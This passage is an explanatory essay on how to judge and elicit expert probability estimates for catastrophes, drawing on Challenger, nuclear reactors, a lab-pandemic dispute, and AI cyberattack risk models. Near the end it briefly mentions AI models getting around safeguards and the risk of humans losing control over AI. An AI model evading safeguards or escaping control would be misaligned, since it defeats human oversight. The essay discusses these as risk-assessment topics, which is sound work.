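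The rule needs one addition, because the person who states a number is often not the person who uses it. An executive who gives an interviewer a p(doom) may intend only to convey a mood. If a legislator then uses that number to choose between two bills, it must be tested as an input to a decision, whatever the executive meant, and the legislator has to find out whether it passes.

How an estimate will be used can also show that a percentage is the wrong thing to ask for. An inspector choosing which safety barrier to strengthen needs to know how little would have to go wrong to cause a catastrophe, and an engineer's account of last year's near misses may be more useful for that than any probability. A treasury dividing a budget among several dangers needs probabilities as well as the size of the losses. It cannot wait until 2050 to see whether the probabilities were accurate, so it has to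 look for reasons now to expect one person's estimates to be better than another's.

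## Judging whether anyone could have the expertise

### Three possible advantages

To forecast better than other people, an expert must have some advantage over them. Rae and Alexander identify three possible ones: private information, an understanding of causes, and general forecasting skill. Suppose a city wants to know the chance that an old suspension bridge will collapse within ten years. An inspector who has seen rust inside the cables has private information. A structural engineer understands why bridges collapse and can calculate how much load the rusting cables will bear. A skilled general forecaster may know nothing about steel, but will look up how often bridges of that age collapse and adjust the rate sensibly for this one.

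Private information helps only if it is relevant to the event. The inspector's knowledge of the cables would be of little use if the main danger were a ship hitting a pier. An understanding of causes can help even when nothing similar has happened before, which makes it especially valuable for new technologies. But the expert's theory has to be sound, and it has to cover the main ways the event could happen. General skill helps only if there are past cases that resemble the future closely enough to extrapolate from. The same is often true of private information, since much of it is knowledge of past cases.

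The advantages also differ in breadth. The inspector's advantage covers one bridge, the engineer's covers most bridges, and the general forecaster's might extend to elections and wars. Nobody knows exactly how far the forecaster's advantage extends. Researchers found the superforecasters through a competition on newsworthy events that emphasized politics, and Rae and Alexander point out that the winners may simply have known a lot about politics and current affairs.

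All three advantages are weakest when there are few relevant past cases and nobody understands the causes well. Many catastrophes that governments worry about are like this.

### Why experience may not build skill

Long experience improves a person's forecasts only if they find out when they were wrong. American weather forecasters routinely state probabilities, get detailed feedback and hear from the people who rely on them (Wright, Bolger and Rowe, *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk*, 2009). Their calibration is excellent, and they have beaten the available statistical methods for some kinds of weather. Blackjack dealers see thousands of hands a week, but in one experiment they were no better calibrated than lay people about how often certain hands occur. The experimenters attributed this to dealers having no reason to pay attention to the frequencies.

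Feedback can also mislead. Wright and colleagues repeat the psychologist Hillel Einhorn's example of a busy waiter who guesses which customers will tip badly and gives them worse service. When they tip badly, the waiter concludes that the guess was right. Similarly, if a government responds to a warning of catastrophe by taking precautions and no catastrophe follows, nobody can easily tell whether the precautions worked or the warning was wrong.

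The main difficulty in learning the probability of rare accidents is how long they take to occur. A career without an accident, like a record of reactor-years without one, does little to distinguish one low rate from another. For example, a specialist who watches 100 chemical plants for 40 years has a 67% chance of seeing no accident if the yearly probability at each plant is 1 in 10,000, and a 96% chance if it is 1 in 100,000.

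When outcomes take years to appear, a profession may train its members to match each other's judgements rather than the outcomes. Life insurance underwriters, for example, judge how likely applicants are to die early, but an applicant they should have refused may not die until 20 years into a 25-year policy. Employers therefore assess trainees by how closely they match senior underwriters' judgements, so agreement among underwriters may reflect their training more than their accuracy.

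Safety engineers face an extreme version of this problem. Rae and Alexander report that standards for safety-critical systems require failure rates too low for anyone to demonstrate, even at the least demanding level. An engineer who certifies that a system meets such a target is really endorsing its design and the process that produced it. The engineer may be well qualified to judge those, but doing so takes a different skill from estimating a probability.

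Fergus Bolger and George Wright reviewed studies of expert judgement in 1994 and found good performance in six and poor performance in nine. They concluded that experts do well when a task lies within their professional experience and they can learn from its results, and badly when either condition fails. They based this explanation on a small number of studies whose results they had already seen, so it is less secure than a prediction confirmed by later studies. But it fits the weather forecasters and the dealers, and readers can check whether both conditions hold when an expert gives a probability.

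### Experts against lay people

Many researchers have believed that experts judge risks more accurately than the public. The main evidence was a study in which Paul Slovic and colleagues asked 15 experts and three groups of lay people to rate the risk of dying from 30 activities and technologies, including nuclear power, smoking and mountain climbing. The experts' ratings correlated at 0.92 with the number of deaths per year, where 1 would be a perfect match. The lay groups' ratings correlated at between 0.50 and 0.62.

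This gap may be weak evidence about accuracy. The researchers asked about "risk", which the experts seem to have taken to mean yearly deaths, while lay people may also have considered whether a danger is voluntary or controllable. The experts included a geographer, an economist and a lawyer, and none of them could have specialised in all 30 hazards.

*Differences in Expert and Lay Judgments of Risk* (Rowe and Wright, 2001) reviewed the nine studies that had by then compared experts with lay people. It found little evidence that experts judge risks differently from the public, or more accurately. In many of the studies, the experts also differed from the lay people in age, sex or education, which could explain the differences in their answers. Only Slovic's study had checked the answers against actual death rates. The belief that experts are more accurate therefore had weak support, but the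 review does not show that experts and lay people are equally accurate.

Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2002), in *An empirical test of the relative validity of expert and lay judgments*, ran a fairer test. They compared a larger group of experts from a single profession, life underwriting, with university students. They asked directly how often various conditions kill people, so nobody had to guess what "risk" meant. Both groups ranked the conditions well, but they overestimated the chance of dying from them and underestimated how much more deadly some are than others. The underwriters did slightly better on several measures.

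If underwriters, who work with mortality data, have only a small advantage over lay people on a subject with good statistics, an expert's job title is a poor reason to expect a large advantage where there are no statistics. But everyone knows something about common causes of death. The gap might be much wider on a subject that lay people know nothing about, such as how a reactor's cooling system fails.

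Experts also tend to be too sure of their answers. Lin and Bier (2008), in *A study of expert overconfidence*, analysed about 5,000 ranges that experts had given for unknown quantities, each with 90% confidence that the true value lay inside. Overconfidence differed significantly between studies, and between experts within a study, so readers can't apply one standard correction to every expert.

McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv (2008), in *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, compared experts and novices. They asked 43 information technology professionals and 92 students at the University of California, San Diego 40 questions. Half were about the technology industry and half about the university, so each group was expert on one half and novice on the other. For each question, participants gave a range that they were 90% confident contained the answer. When the answer was a percentage, the experts'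 ranges contained it 44% of the time and the novices' 41%. For quantities, the figures were 43% and 36%.

But the middle of an expert's range was closer to the truth, and on the percentage questions the experts' ranges were also narrower. This only partly fits Rae and Alexander's claim that experts give narrower ranges than lay people without being more accurate. The experts' best guesses were better, but the experts were far too certain of them. A second experiment suggests that readers won't allow enough for this overconfidence. When McKenzie and colleagues described the percentage questions to 136 other students, the students expected the experts' ranges to contain the truth about 75% of the time.

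### What goes wrong with rare events

A probability isn't hard to estimate just because it is low. Goodwin and Wright (2010), in *The limits of forecasting methods in anticipating rare events*, give the example of the British national lottery, whose odds anyone can calculate because everyone knows how the draw works. The probability of most catastrophes is hard to estimate because people lack both this sort of knowledge and a long record of past cases.

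Goodwin and Wright describe six causes of poor forecasts, each of which undermines at least one of the three advantages. There may be too few similar past cases, or those cases may be out of date or too small a sample to include extreme ones. Either problem weakens private information about the past and general forecasting skill. People may also fit the wrong statistical model to good data. For example, if stock prices followed the bell curve that many financial models assumed, the October 1987 crash would have been a fall of 20 standard deviations, which should not happen in billions of lifetimes of the universe.

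Experts who rely on their understanding can be wrong for other reasons. They may agree on a causal theory that fits the past but is wrong, or that stops applying when conditions change. They may share everyone else's biases, such as judging an event likely because it is easy to remember. They may also look at a problem from only one angle. Goodwin and Wright suggest this happened before the financial crisis of 2008, when industry insiders failed to notice causes that seem obvious in hindsight.

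Even when experts see the outcomes of their forecasts, they may not learn from them. Philip Tetlock collected 82,361 political and economic forecasts from experts, who performed worse than chance, according to Goodwin and Wright. Tetlock found that the experts were skilled at explaining away their errors, for instance by saying that only the timing was off.

Results over long periods are more mixed. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* found that accuracy fell faster on topics where experts had no advantage in shorter-range forecasts. It also found that the experts' advantage depended on which events happened to occur. The advantage would have been larger if Iran had acquired nuclear weapons before 2022, and it would have disappeared if there had been a nuclear war. Because one event can change whether a whole group of forecasters appears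 to have an advantage, even a long-range record is weak evidence about who can foresee catastrophes.

### Where experts do have an advantage

The evidence against experts comes mostly from tasks that lack a good causal model. By contrast, engineers can calculate whether a loaded beam will hold, and fire specialists can model how a fire will spread through a building. Rae and Alexander add the examples of short-term weather forecasts and climate models. In each case the expert uses scientific principles to work out a system's future state from its present state. The expert still has to choose a model and its settings, but is better placed to do so than a lay person.

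Experts' advantage is greatest when their model needs only a few physical laws from one field, and it shrinks when nobody is sure what the model should include. Predicting how much a given amount of carbon dioxide will warm the planet is therefore a very different task from predicting what governments will do about it, though an estimate of the damage from climate change depends on both. The forecasting researcher J. Scott Armstrong argues that a little knowledge of a subject improves forecasts but that further expertise adds nothing. That is plausible for sales or elections, but hard to believe for predicting whether a bridge will hold, because someone who half understands the calculation can get it badly wrong.

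Rae and Alexander conclude that expert judgement plausibly deserves special weight only for well-understood local causal mechanisms, meaning those confined to a system the experts know, such as how a seal behaves in the cold. When specialists agree about such a mechanism, planners should take the agreement seriously. But the specialists may still have no idea how often the conditions that trigger it will arise.

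### The Space Shuttle

The loss of the Space Shuttle Challenger shows how valuable local knowledge can be. Cold weather had stiffened the rubber seals in the booster rockets, and the Shuttle exploded after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price 2023) recounts how Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the booster supplier, Thiokol, had warned managers about the seals six months earlier. The day before the launch, with freezing temperatures forecast, he and four colleagues argued for hours against going ahead. NASA officials objected, and Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers. Boisjoly could give a useful warning without an accurate probability for the whole Shuttle, because he understood one part and knew that the next morning would be unusually dangerous for it.

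People at NASA also estimated the probability of losing the whole vehicle, and their estimates differed by a factor of about 1,000. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the Challenger accident, reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* (1986) that working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle on a given flight at roughly 1 in 100, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. He pointed out that at the managers' figure, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

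NASA flew 135 Shuttle missions and lost two orbiters, Challenger and, in 2003, Columbia. If the engineers' figure had been right for every flight, the chance of exactly two losses would have been about 24%. If the managers' figure had been right, the chance would have been less than one in a million. Exactly two losses were about 260,000 times as likely under the engineers' figure as under the managers'.

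That comparison favors the engineers, though, because Feynman collected their estimates after the Challenger accident, when everybody knew that a Shuttle could explode. A fairer test uses only the 110 flights after Challenger, in which NASA lost one Shuttle. The chance of this was about 37% on the engineers' figure and 0.11% on the managers', so the engineers' figure still fits the outcome better, by a factor of more than 300. Price describes the managers' number as the level of risk they aimed for. If so, part of their mistake was to treat a target as an estimate.

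Even the engineers were probably too optimistic about the early flights. Near the end of the programme, NASA's safety office recalculated the risk of past flights using what it had learned in 30 years of operations. It concluded that the Shuttle had become ten times safer since its first flight in 1981, according to a Florida Today report on collectSPACE, a space history website. Two of the 135 flights ended in disaster, an average of about 1 in 68, and if the risk fell that much, the first crews must have faced worse odds than that. John Shannon, the programme's manager, said there had been no way to know the real risk at the time.

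Other new rockets have also failed on early flights much more often than formal risk assessments predicted, according to Cross and Vesely's *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data*. Analysts typically model a mature rocket, after testing and experience have removed many faults. Anyone given an expert's probability for a new technology should therefore ask whether it describes the first version or a later, improved one.

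### Nuclear reactors

Nuclear reactors have a much longer record than the Shuttle, but people disagree about how to count the accidents. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975, led by the engineer Norman Rasmussen, estimated that an American reactor had about a 1 in 20,000 chance per year of a core melt, an accident in which the fuel overheats and melts. In 1990 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published NUREG-1150, a study of five plants. For accidents that began inside the plant, NUREG-1150 estimated the chance of severe core damage at about 4 in a million per year at the safest plant and about 3 in 10,000 per year at the least safe.

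The world's power reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years, roughly 5,000 of them in the United States. The best-known accidents destroyed one reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, one at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima in 2011. The table compares three ways of counting them with the 1975 estimate.

| What one counts | Number | Observed rate per reactor-year | Chance of at least this many if the 1975 figure were right |
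|---|---|---|---|
| Reactors with core melts, United States | 1 | 1 in 5,000 | 22% |
| Accidents, worldwide | 3 | 1 in 6,700 | 8% |
| Reactors with core melts, worldwide | 5 | 1 in 4,000 | 0.4% |

There is an argument for each count. Rasmussen's team studied American reactors, so it is unfair to test their estimate on Chernobyl, a Soviet reactor with a very different design. The American record alone fits the estimate reasonably well, but it would also fit a rate several times higher. Counting all five reactors makes the estimate look badly wrong, but the calculation behind the 0.4% assumes that the reactors failed independently, and at Fukushima one tsunami knocked out the cooling of all three. Yet counting Fukushima as a single accident ignores the fact that one event can destroy several reactors on the same site. A stricter definition of an accident would lower the count, and a looser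 one would add cases such as the partial fuel melts at Saint-Laurent in France in 1969 and 1980.

The record therefore rules out the most optimistic figures as an average for the world's reactors, but it doesn't settle whether Rasmussen's figure was right for the reactors he studied. It is also of little use for estimating the risk from a new reactor today, since operators changed their equipment and training after each accident. An official review in 1978 had already concluded that nobody could tell whether Rasmussen's probabilities were too high or too low, and that he had greatly understated the uncertainty.

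Rasmussen's team gave a more useful account of how an accident might start than of how often accidents would happen. Regulators at the time worried most about the sudden break of a large pipe, but the team found that small leaks and human error contributed more to the danger. Four years later a valve at Three Mile Island stuck open, and the operators misread what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling.

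### Two estimates of a laboratory pandemic

Experts can disagree far more than this while using the same method. In 2014 the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the physician Thomas Inglesby estimated the chance that research on modified flu viruses would cause a pandemic. Ron Fouchier, a virologist whose laboratory did such research, replied with his own estimate. Beard and colleagues point out that both sides used the same simple model, yet their estimates differed by a factor of more than ten million.

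The model multiplies two probabilities:

P(pandemic) = P(a worker becomes infected) × P(the infection spreads widely, if a worker is infected).

Lipsitch and Inglesby estimated the chance of a laboratory infection from the record of American high-containment laboratories, which had four infections in about 2,000 laboratory-years, or 0.2% a year. They took the chance that an infection would start a pandemic from models of how flu spreads, which gave between 5% and 60%. Multiplying the two gives a chance of a pandemic of roughly 0.01% to 0.1% for each year that one laboratory does the research. Fouchier estimated less than one pandemic in 33 billion years, or about 0.000000003% a year.

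Most of the gap comes from how Fouchier treated safety precautions. He argued that the American record did not represent his laboratory, which had stricter containment, vaccinated its staff and had plans to treat and isolate anyone exposed to the virus. He therefore reduced the probabilities to allow for these measures. Seven precautions that each cut the risk tenfold would together cut it by a factor of ten million if they worked independently. The two sides disagreed mainly about whether his laboratory was comparable to the others and how much its precautions reduced the risk, rather than about the formula.

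Fouchier's point about the record was reasonable, since none of the four infections involved a flu virus and laboratories do differ. He also had information about his own laboratory that outsiders lacked. But he had no data on how often all of its precautions would fail together, and some of them share a weakness. A worker who doesn't notice an exposure will neither take antiviral drugs nor go into isolation, so those two measures aren't independent. Laboratories in Singapore, Taipei and Beijing also had safety rules, but in 2003 and 2004 the SARS virus infected workers in all three cities, and it spread from the Beijing laboratory to other people.

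Both sides also had a stake in the dispute, since Lipsitch and Inglesby wanted a moratorium on the research and Fouchier wanted to continue it. Their motives do not show who was right, but the data favour Lipsitch and Inglesby. Their estimate rests on a small record of real infections, while Fouchier's depends on a long series of reductions that nobody could test in combination. Lipsitch and Inglesby's range is the better starting point for a laboratory of this kind, though good evidence about particular precautions could justify going some way below it.

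### A checklist for five hazards

Three questions help show whether anyone could have the expertise needed to estimate a probability. Are there enough similar past cases? Do specialists agree on a causal theory that has passed independent tests? Have the people giving the estimate made many similar forecasts and learned how they turned out? The table gives the answers for five hazards.

| Hazard | Data | Causal theory | Feedback | What experts can best judge |
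|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid impact | Good: craters and telescope surveys | Strong: the laws of motion | Frequent, on predicted orbits | The probability itself |
| Very large volcanic eruption | Patchy: a geological record that is open to interpretation | Partial | Regular for small eruptions, none for the largest | A rough long-run rate, and warning signs at a particular volcano |
| Reactor accident | Many reactor-years, few severe accidents | Strong for components, weaker for operators and shared failures | Frequent on faults, rare on core melts | How an accident could start and which barriers are weak |
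| Engineered pandemic | Few laboratory escapes, no known case of a deliberate pandemic | Partial for the biology, weak for people's intentions | Some on infections, almost none on pandemics | Whether a given virus could spread, and how a laboratory could fail |
| Loss of control over AI | None for the event itself, some on how AI systems misbehave | Disputed | Fast on the behaviour of current systems, none on the event | What current systems can do and which safeguards fail |

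Strength in one kind of evidence can partly make up for weakness in another. Nobody has watched a large asteroid destroy a city, but every night astronomers check the laws of motion that such an asteroid would follow. Past cases alone are less reassuring. Beard and colleagues mention a widely cited estimate of how often supervolcanoes erupt that many volcanologists consider too pessimistic, although both sides are interpreting the same kind of rock. They also quote a researcher on extreme solar storms who could say only that the probability was "somewhere between vanishingly unlikely and surprisingly likely".

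Whether anyone could have the expertise also depends on how narrowly one defines the hazard. A virologist may be an excellent judge of whether a mutation helps a virus spread through the air but have no special insight into whether a terrorist group will try to make such a virus. A single probability for "engineered pandemic" combines both judgments, and the virologist is an expert on only the first.

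AI has the weakest answers of the five. Price notes that the Challenger engineers had helped design the system whose failure they predicted, and that expertise is much less clear-cut for AI, where leading researchers disagree about whether there is an existential risk at all. AI researchers get quick feedback when they test a model, and someone who has repeatedly seen models get around a safeguard has good reason to say that it doesn't work. But estimating the probability that humanity loses control on the basis of such failures requires a theory of how one leads to the other, and specialists have not agreed on one.

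None of this makes loss of control less likely. When nobody has the expertise to estimate a danger well, a confident estimate of 0.01% has no better support than one of 20%, and it needs evidence just as much.

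## Asking the question

An expert who understands a hazard well can still give a useless estimate if the question is vague or the answer form suggests a particular answer. Elicitation, a documented procedure for obtaining probabilities from experts, is meant to prevent this, and much of the work happens before anyone gives an estimate.

### Fixing the event and its conditions

Suppose a health ministry asks experts for "the chance of a catastrophic engineered pandemic". One expert may take this to mean a million deaths in the next decade, and another the collapse of civilisation at any time this century. The ministry would do better to ask, "What is the probability that, between the start of 2027 and the end of 2036, a virus or bacterium modified by people kills at least a million people, if governments keep roughly their present safety rules?" This version specifies the event, the threshold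 of harm, the period and the background policy. The ministry can test the wording by imagining someone who knows everything that will happen by the end of 2036. If that person would still need to ask what a word means before answering yes or no, the wording is not yet precise enough. Here they might ask which deaths count, since a pandemic kills some people directly and others because the hospitals are full.

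The conditions stated in a question can matter as much as the event it asks about. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* asked 46 experts for the yearly probability of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median answer was 0.3%. The median rose to 1.5% when the experts assumed that large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, gain several abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at troubleshooting laboratory work.

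Small changes of wording can also change the event being forecast. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a survey that gave each participant one of three questions about human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. One asked about "future AI advances" as the cause, one about human inability to control advanced AI, and one about AI advances within the next 100 years. The last two are special cases of the first, so a consistent person could not give either of them a higher probability. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), Kestin and Soares asked the audience at a Harvard talk what "unimpeded" AI development would lead to. The audience's median was far higher than AI researchers had given in other surveys. Kestin and Soares list the word "unimpeded", which excludes every future in which governments step in, among the possible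 reasons.

### Choosing and briefing the panel

For the ministry's question, the panel might include virologists, people who run secure laboratories, people who study terrorist groups and a few general forecasters. In *Risk and expert judgment*, a set of slides for a talk, Burgman warns against relying on the person everyone believes knows the most. He recommends groups that differ in age, background and style of thinking, because people with the same training and data tend to make the same mistakes.

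Organisers should record who declined as well as who took part. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) approached 43 cybersecurity experts for *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, and nine accepted. Many of the others may have been busy. But if, in a similar study, the nine who accepted gave an average of 20% and the 34 who didn't would have given 5%, the average for all 43 would be about 8%. Readers can't correct for this without knowing what the missing people think, but a record of who declined helps them see how far the average could be off.

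Everyone on the panel then needs the same evidence, including past frequencies and the main arguments for high and low answers. A briefing can cause anchoring, where people stay too close to a number they have just seen, even when they have good reason to move away from it. Murray and colleagues note this danger in their own work, because they asked reviewers to correct finished estimates, and reviewers who had to build the estimates themselves might have reached different ones. Leaving out past frequencies would still be worse, because experts would then have to guess them. An organiser can reduce anchoring by asking experts for a rough answer before showing them anyone else's estimate.

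### Investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate

The IDEA protocol is one of the most fully specified ways to run a panel, and its name lists its four steps. In the "investigate" step, experts study the question and the evidence, and each privately answers it and gives reasons. For a probability, Burgman has them answer in a fixed order:

- What is the lowest probability you think is realistic?
- What is the highest?
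- What is your best estimate?

When the unknown is a quantity, such as the cost of an attack, experts give a lower and an upper bound and state how confident they are that the true value lies between them.

Asking for the bounds first makes experts think about how they could be wrong before they commit to a best estimate. Soll, Palley and colleagues, in *Overconfidence in probability distributions*, found that people know their knowledge is incomplete but fail to widen their estimates to allow for it. Bounds on a probability are harder to interpret than bounds on a cost, because a single event will never reveal a "true" probability of 3%, but they still indicate how unsure the experts are of their estimate.

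In the "discuss" step, the experts see each other's answers and reasons and talk them over with a facilitator, but they do not have to agree. According to *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), a pilot for the cyberattack study, the purpose is to clear up ambiguous language, share evidence and encourage critical thinking. Suppose five experts answer the ministry's question with 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1% and 8%, and the discussion reveals that the fifth misread it and included natural pandemics. In the "estimate" step, everyone answers again in private, this time with 0.1%, 0.3%, 0.5%, 0.8% and 1%. In the "aggregate" step, the organisers combine the answers with a formula. A simple average gives 0.54%, compared with 1.96% for the first set of answers, and most of the difference comes from correcting the misreading.

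Discussion also has risks, because a senior person may dominate it or people may move towards the group to avoid the discomfort of disagreeing. The private second answer limits this pressure but does not remove it. Experts also don't always allow for disagreement in their ranges. An expert whose best guess is far from everyone else's has some reason to be less certain, so Murray and colleagues checked whether such guesses came with wider ranges. The correlation between a guess's distance from the others and the width of its range varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, and averaged 0.38.

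Delphi, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, is older and keeps the experts apart. They answer in writing, a facilitator circulates an anonymous summary of the estimates and arguments, and they revise until the answers settle. Because the experts never meet, they can't be overawed by a colleague, but misunderstandings take longer to surface because they can't ask each other what they meant. The 272-expert survey of AI risks described earlier was a Delphi study. According to *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026), a three-round study usually takes three to four months, and some experts charge several hundred dollars an hour.

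Unlike the other two methods, SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, ends with the experts trying to agree on one probability distribution, which shows how likely each possible value is. They usually meet with a trained facilitator, make private judgements and compare them before seeking agreement. The agreed distribution should represent what a rational outsider might believe after hearing the whole discussion. Experts can build a distribution by placing counters in columns, and there is some support for using a graphical method like this. *Lay understanding of probability distributions* (2014) found that lay people were substantially more accurate with a graphical tool than with the standard method of stating answers. SHELF gives the user a single result with an agreed justification. This can be a drawback for a disputed catastrophe, because a compromise distribution may hide that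 half the panel thinks the danger is negligible and the other half thinks it is serious. IDEA is the safer choice in that case, if the organisers publish the individual answers along with the average.

### How wording moves answers

Experts often prefer words such as "unlikely" to numbers, and organisations sometimes try to standardise these words by giving each a numerical range. In an experiment with 1,202 people, Mandel and Irwin (2023) found that readers followed such a scheme better when they saw a number, alone or next to the word, than when they saw only the word. Numbers also helped them tell low probabilities from high ones. For catastrophes, even a well-defined word may be too broad. The United Nations climate panel uses "exceptionally unlikely" for anything from 0 to 1%, which covers both one chance in 200 and one in a billion.

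Logically equivalent questions can also get different answers, an effect psychologists call framing. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) asked some AI experts for the year by which an event would have a given probability, and others for the probability that it would happen by a given year. Someone who gives 2045 as the year by which the chance reaches 50% should also say 50% when asked about 2045. But the two framings produced different results for every prediction in the survey. The researchers averaged the results, which is reasonable when nobody knows which framing is better, but an average of two biased answers is unbiased only if the biases cancel.

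The way a probability is written affects how large it feels. According to *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023), people generally see "5%" as less risky than "1 in 20", and "1 in 20" as less risky than "5 in 100", although all three are the same. Below 1%, frequencies may still be easier to use than percentages with decimals. Risks are easier to compare when the second number stays fixed, as in "50 in 10,000 against 2 in 10,000" rather than "1 in 200 against 1 in 5,000".

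### From 5% to one in 15 million

The Forecasting Research Institute found a much larger effect when it asked several hundred members of the public about human extinction. Ezra Karger, its research director, described the experiment in an interview, Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Participants first gave their estimates as ordinary percentages. The median was 5% for extinction from any cause by 2100, and 2% for extinction caused by AI.

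The institute then asked the same people again in a different format. It gave them examples of events with known probabilities, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and asked them to fill in the X in "a 1 in X chance". The median for extinction fell by a factor of 750,000, to 1 in 15 million, and the median for extinction caused by AI fell by a factor of 600,000, to 1 in 30 million.

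Nobody learned anything about extinction between the two surveys that could justify such a change. The institute changed the scale and added the examples at the same time, so it is less clear which part of the new form caused the change in answers. When it removed the lowest examples in follow-up work, several people chose the lowest number that remained. They may have meant only "very unlikely", without having a particular probability in mind. If so, the original 5% may have been no more exact, because people who want to say "small but not zero" on a percentage scale tend to choose a small whole number, which can't be lower than 1%.

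This makes agreement between separate surveys weaker evidence than it might seem. *Public opinion about existential risk*, a survey of 395 Americans, also found a median of 5% for extinction, within 100 years. If both surveys used percentages, part of the agreement may come from the scale. Surveys agree less about AI in any case. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, found a median of around 15% among Americans for extinction from AI by 2100, although the most common answer was about 1%.

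Examples can also improve an answer. During the interview, Karger asked Luisa Rodriguez to estimate the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than one in a million. When he told her the figure for lightning, she reasoned that stings probably kill more people and changed her answer to 1 in 70,000. The true figure is about 1 in 50,000. She had a good reason to rank stings above lightning, but people asked about extinction have no comparable way to place it on the list. Karger warned that one success does not show that examples help on average.

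As of his September 2024 interview, the institute had not tried the second form on experts or superforecasters. People who had thought about the subject for years would probably change their answers less. But even a hundredfold drop would turn 3% into 0.03%, so organisers should test their panel for the effect. They could split the panel at random, ask one half for percentages and the other for "1 in X" odds, with examples spread evenly from 1 in 2 to 1 in 10 million, and publish both results. If the two halves' answers differ by a factor of 1,000, nobody should base a decision on the difference between 1% and 2%.

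### Breaking a question into steps

Many catastrophes need several things to go wrong in sequence, and an expert may find it easier to judge each step than the whole. Suppose an attack on a power grid has five steps: the attackers get into the network, take over an administrator's account, reach the control system, avoid detection and shut down the supply. The probability of the whole is the product

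P(all five) = P(1) × P(2 given 1) × P(3 given 1 and 2) × …

and so on to the fifth. If every factor is 0.5, the result is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. If every factor is 0.8, it is about 33%. Two experts might both describe each step as "quite possible" and differ tenfold about the attack. Modest errors also build up if they all lean the same way. If the right factor is 0.6 and a cautious expert writes 0.5 each time, the final answer is too low by a factor of about 2.5.

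The word "given" matters in the formula because success at one step can change the probability of success at the next. Half of all attackers might be skilled and succeed at any step 90% of the time, while the other half are amateurs who succeed 10% of the time. An expert asked about each of five steps separately could correctly say 50% every time, and multiplying those answers would give 3%. But attackers who get through the first step are mostly skilled, so their chance at the second is 82%, and by the fourth it is about 90%. The right answer for the whole attack is almost 30%. Fouchier's estimate for his flu laboratory had a similar problem, because some of the laboratory's precautions could fail together.

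A chain also describes only one route. If four other independent routes each have the same 3% chance, the probability that at least one succeeds is about 14%. Experts who work carefully through a single route can mistake its low probability for the answer to the original question. The way people read probabilities may lower their estimates further. In *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect*, Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves (2024) discuss a finding that people judge an outcome less likely after seeing the probability of every separate route to it. When they reanalysed the original experiments, a small group of people with extremely low answers accounted for a substantial part of the effect. Organisers should therefore look at individual answers before concluding that a whole panel has become more optimistic.

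Breaking up a question helps most when different specialists understand different steps, or when some steps have good data. It also makes errors easier to find. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, give the example of a model that predicts a tenfold rise in yearly damage. If actual damage doesn't rise, reviewers know the model is wrong somewhere. Separating the steps can also show where to intervene. In GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI Enabled Computer Worms*, the main bottleneck for a highly destructive worm is finding a rare kind of software flaw that lets the worm spread without anyone clicking on anything, so defenders know which ability to watch for.

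Splitting a forecast into steps does more harm than good when the steps are artificial, or when experts know the outcome better than its parts. A doctor may have a good sense of how often a certain operation fails without being able to give probabilities for a dozen stages of it. For a subject as unsettled as extinction from AI, the choice of steps is also disputed. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) dealt with this by asking experts what would change their minds. Interviews with 21 AI specialists and three superforecasters produced 75 forecasting questions. Such questions are useful even if their answers can't be multiplied into a final probability, because they show what evidence to look for. If an organiser does want a final probability, it makes sense to ask for it both directly and in steps. A large gap between the two answers is a reason to look for dependent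 steps or missing routes to the outcome.

### From benchmark scores to attack probabilities

The cyberattack study by Murray and colleagues shows how this works on a large scale. They built nine models, each for one kind of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by a major state. In each model, the expected yearly damage depends on the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage if it does. The chance of success depends in turn on a chain of up to 14 steps. The researchers used records of past attacks to set starting values for a world without useful AI, and had a specialist review each model.

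They then needed to know how AI would change those values. AI companies measure their models' hacking ability with benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. One of the two benchmarks in the study, Cybench, has 40 hacking puzzles, ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve them. Experts looked at a puzzle and imagined attackers had an AI that could solve it but nothing harder. They then estimated the attackers' chance of succeeding at a given step, assuming the previous step had succeeded. Repeating this with harder puzzles gave a table that converts a benchmark score into a probability.

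The conversion is the weakest step, because nobody has data on how often criminals succeed with an AI that can solve one puzzle but not the next. A commenter on *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a post about the models, argued that it would be better to describe a real AI system in detail to cybersecurity experts and ask them directly how much damage it would do. Krys, one of the modellers, replied that experts had found some puzzles irrelevant to the step they had to judge, and that the team planned to add other evidence, such as records of incidents. The objection is strongest for new systems, because experts may know much more about them than a score shows. But a direct estimate would be harder to check, because nobody could see which part of it was wrong.

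A human panel made estimates for only one of the nine models, which covers ransomware attacks on small businesses. The panel's nine members followed the IDEA protocol, with superforecasters leading the discussion. Each had to make 50 estimates with ranges and reasons, and then revise them. Doing this for every model would have taken too long, so for the other eight the researchers instructed a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five different imaginary specialists. One human expert then checked the results for implausible values.

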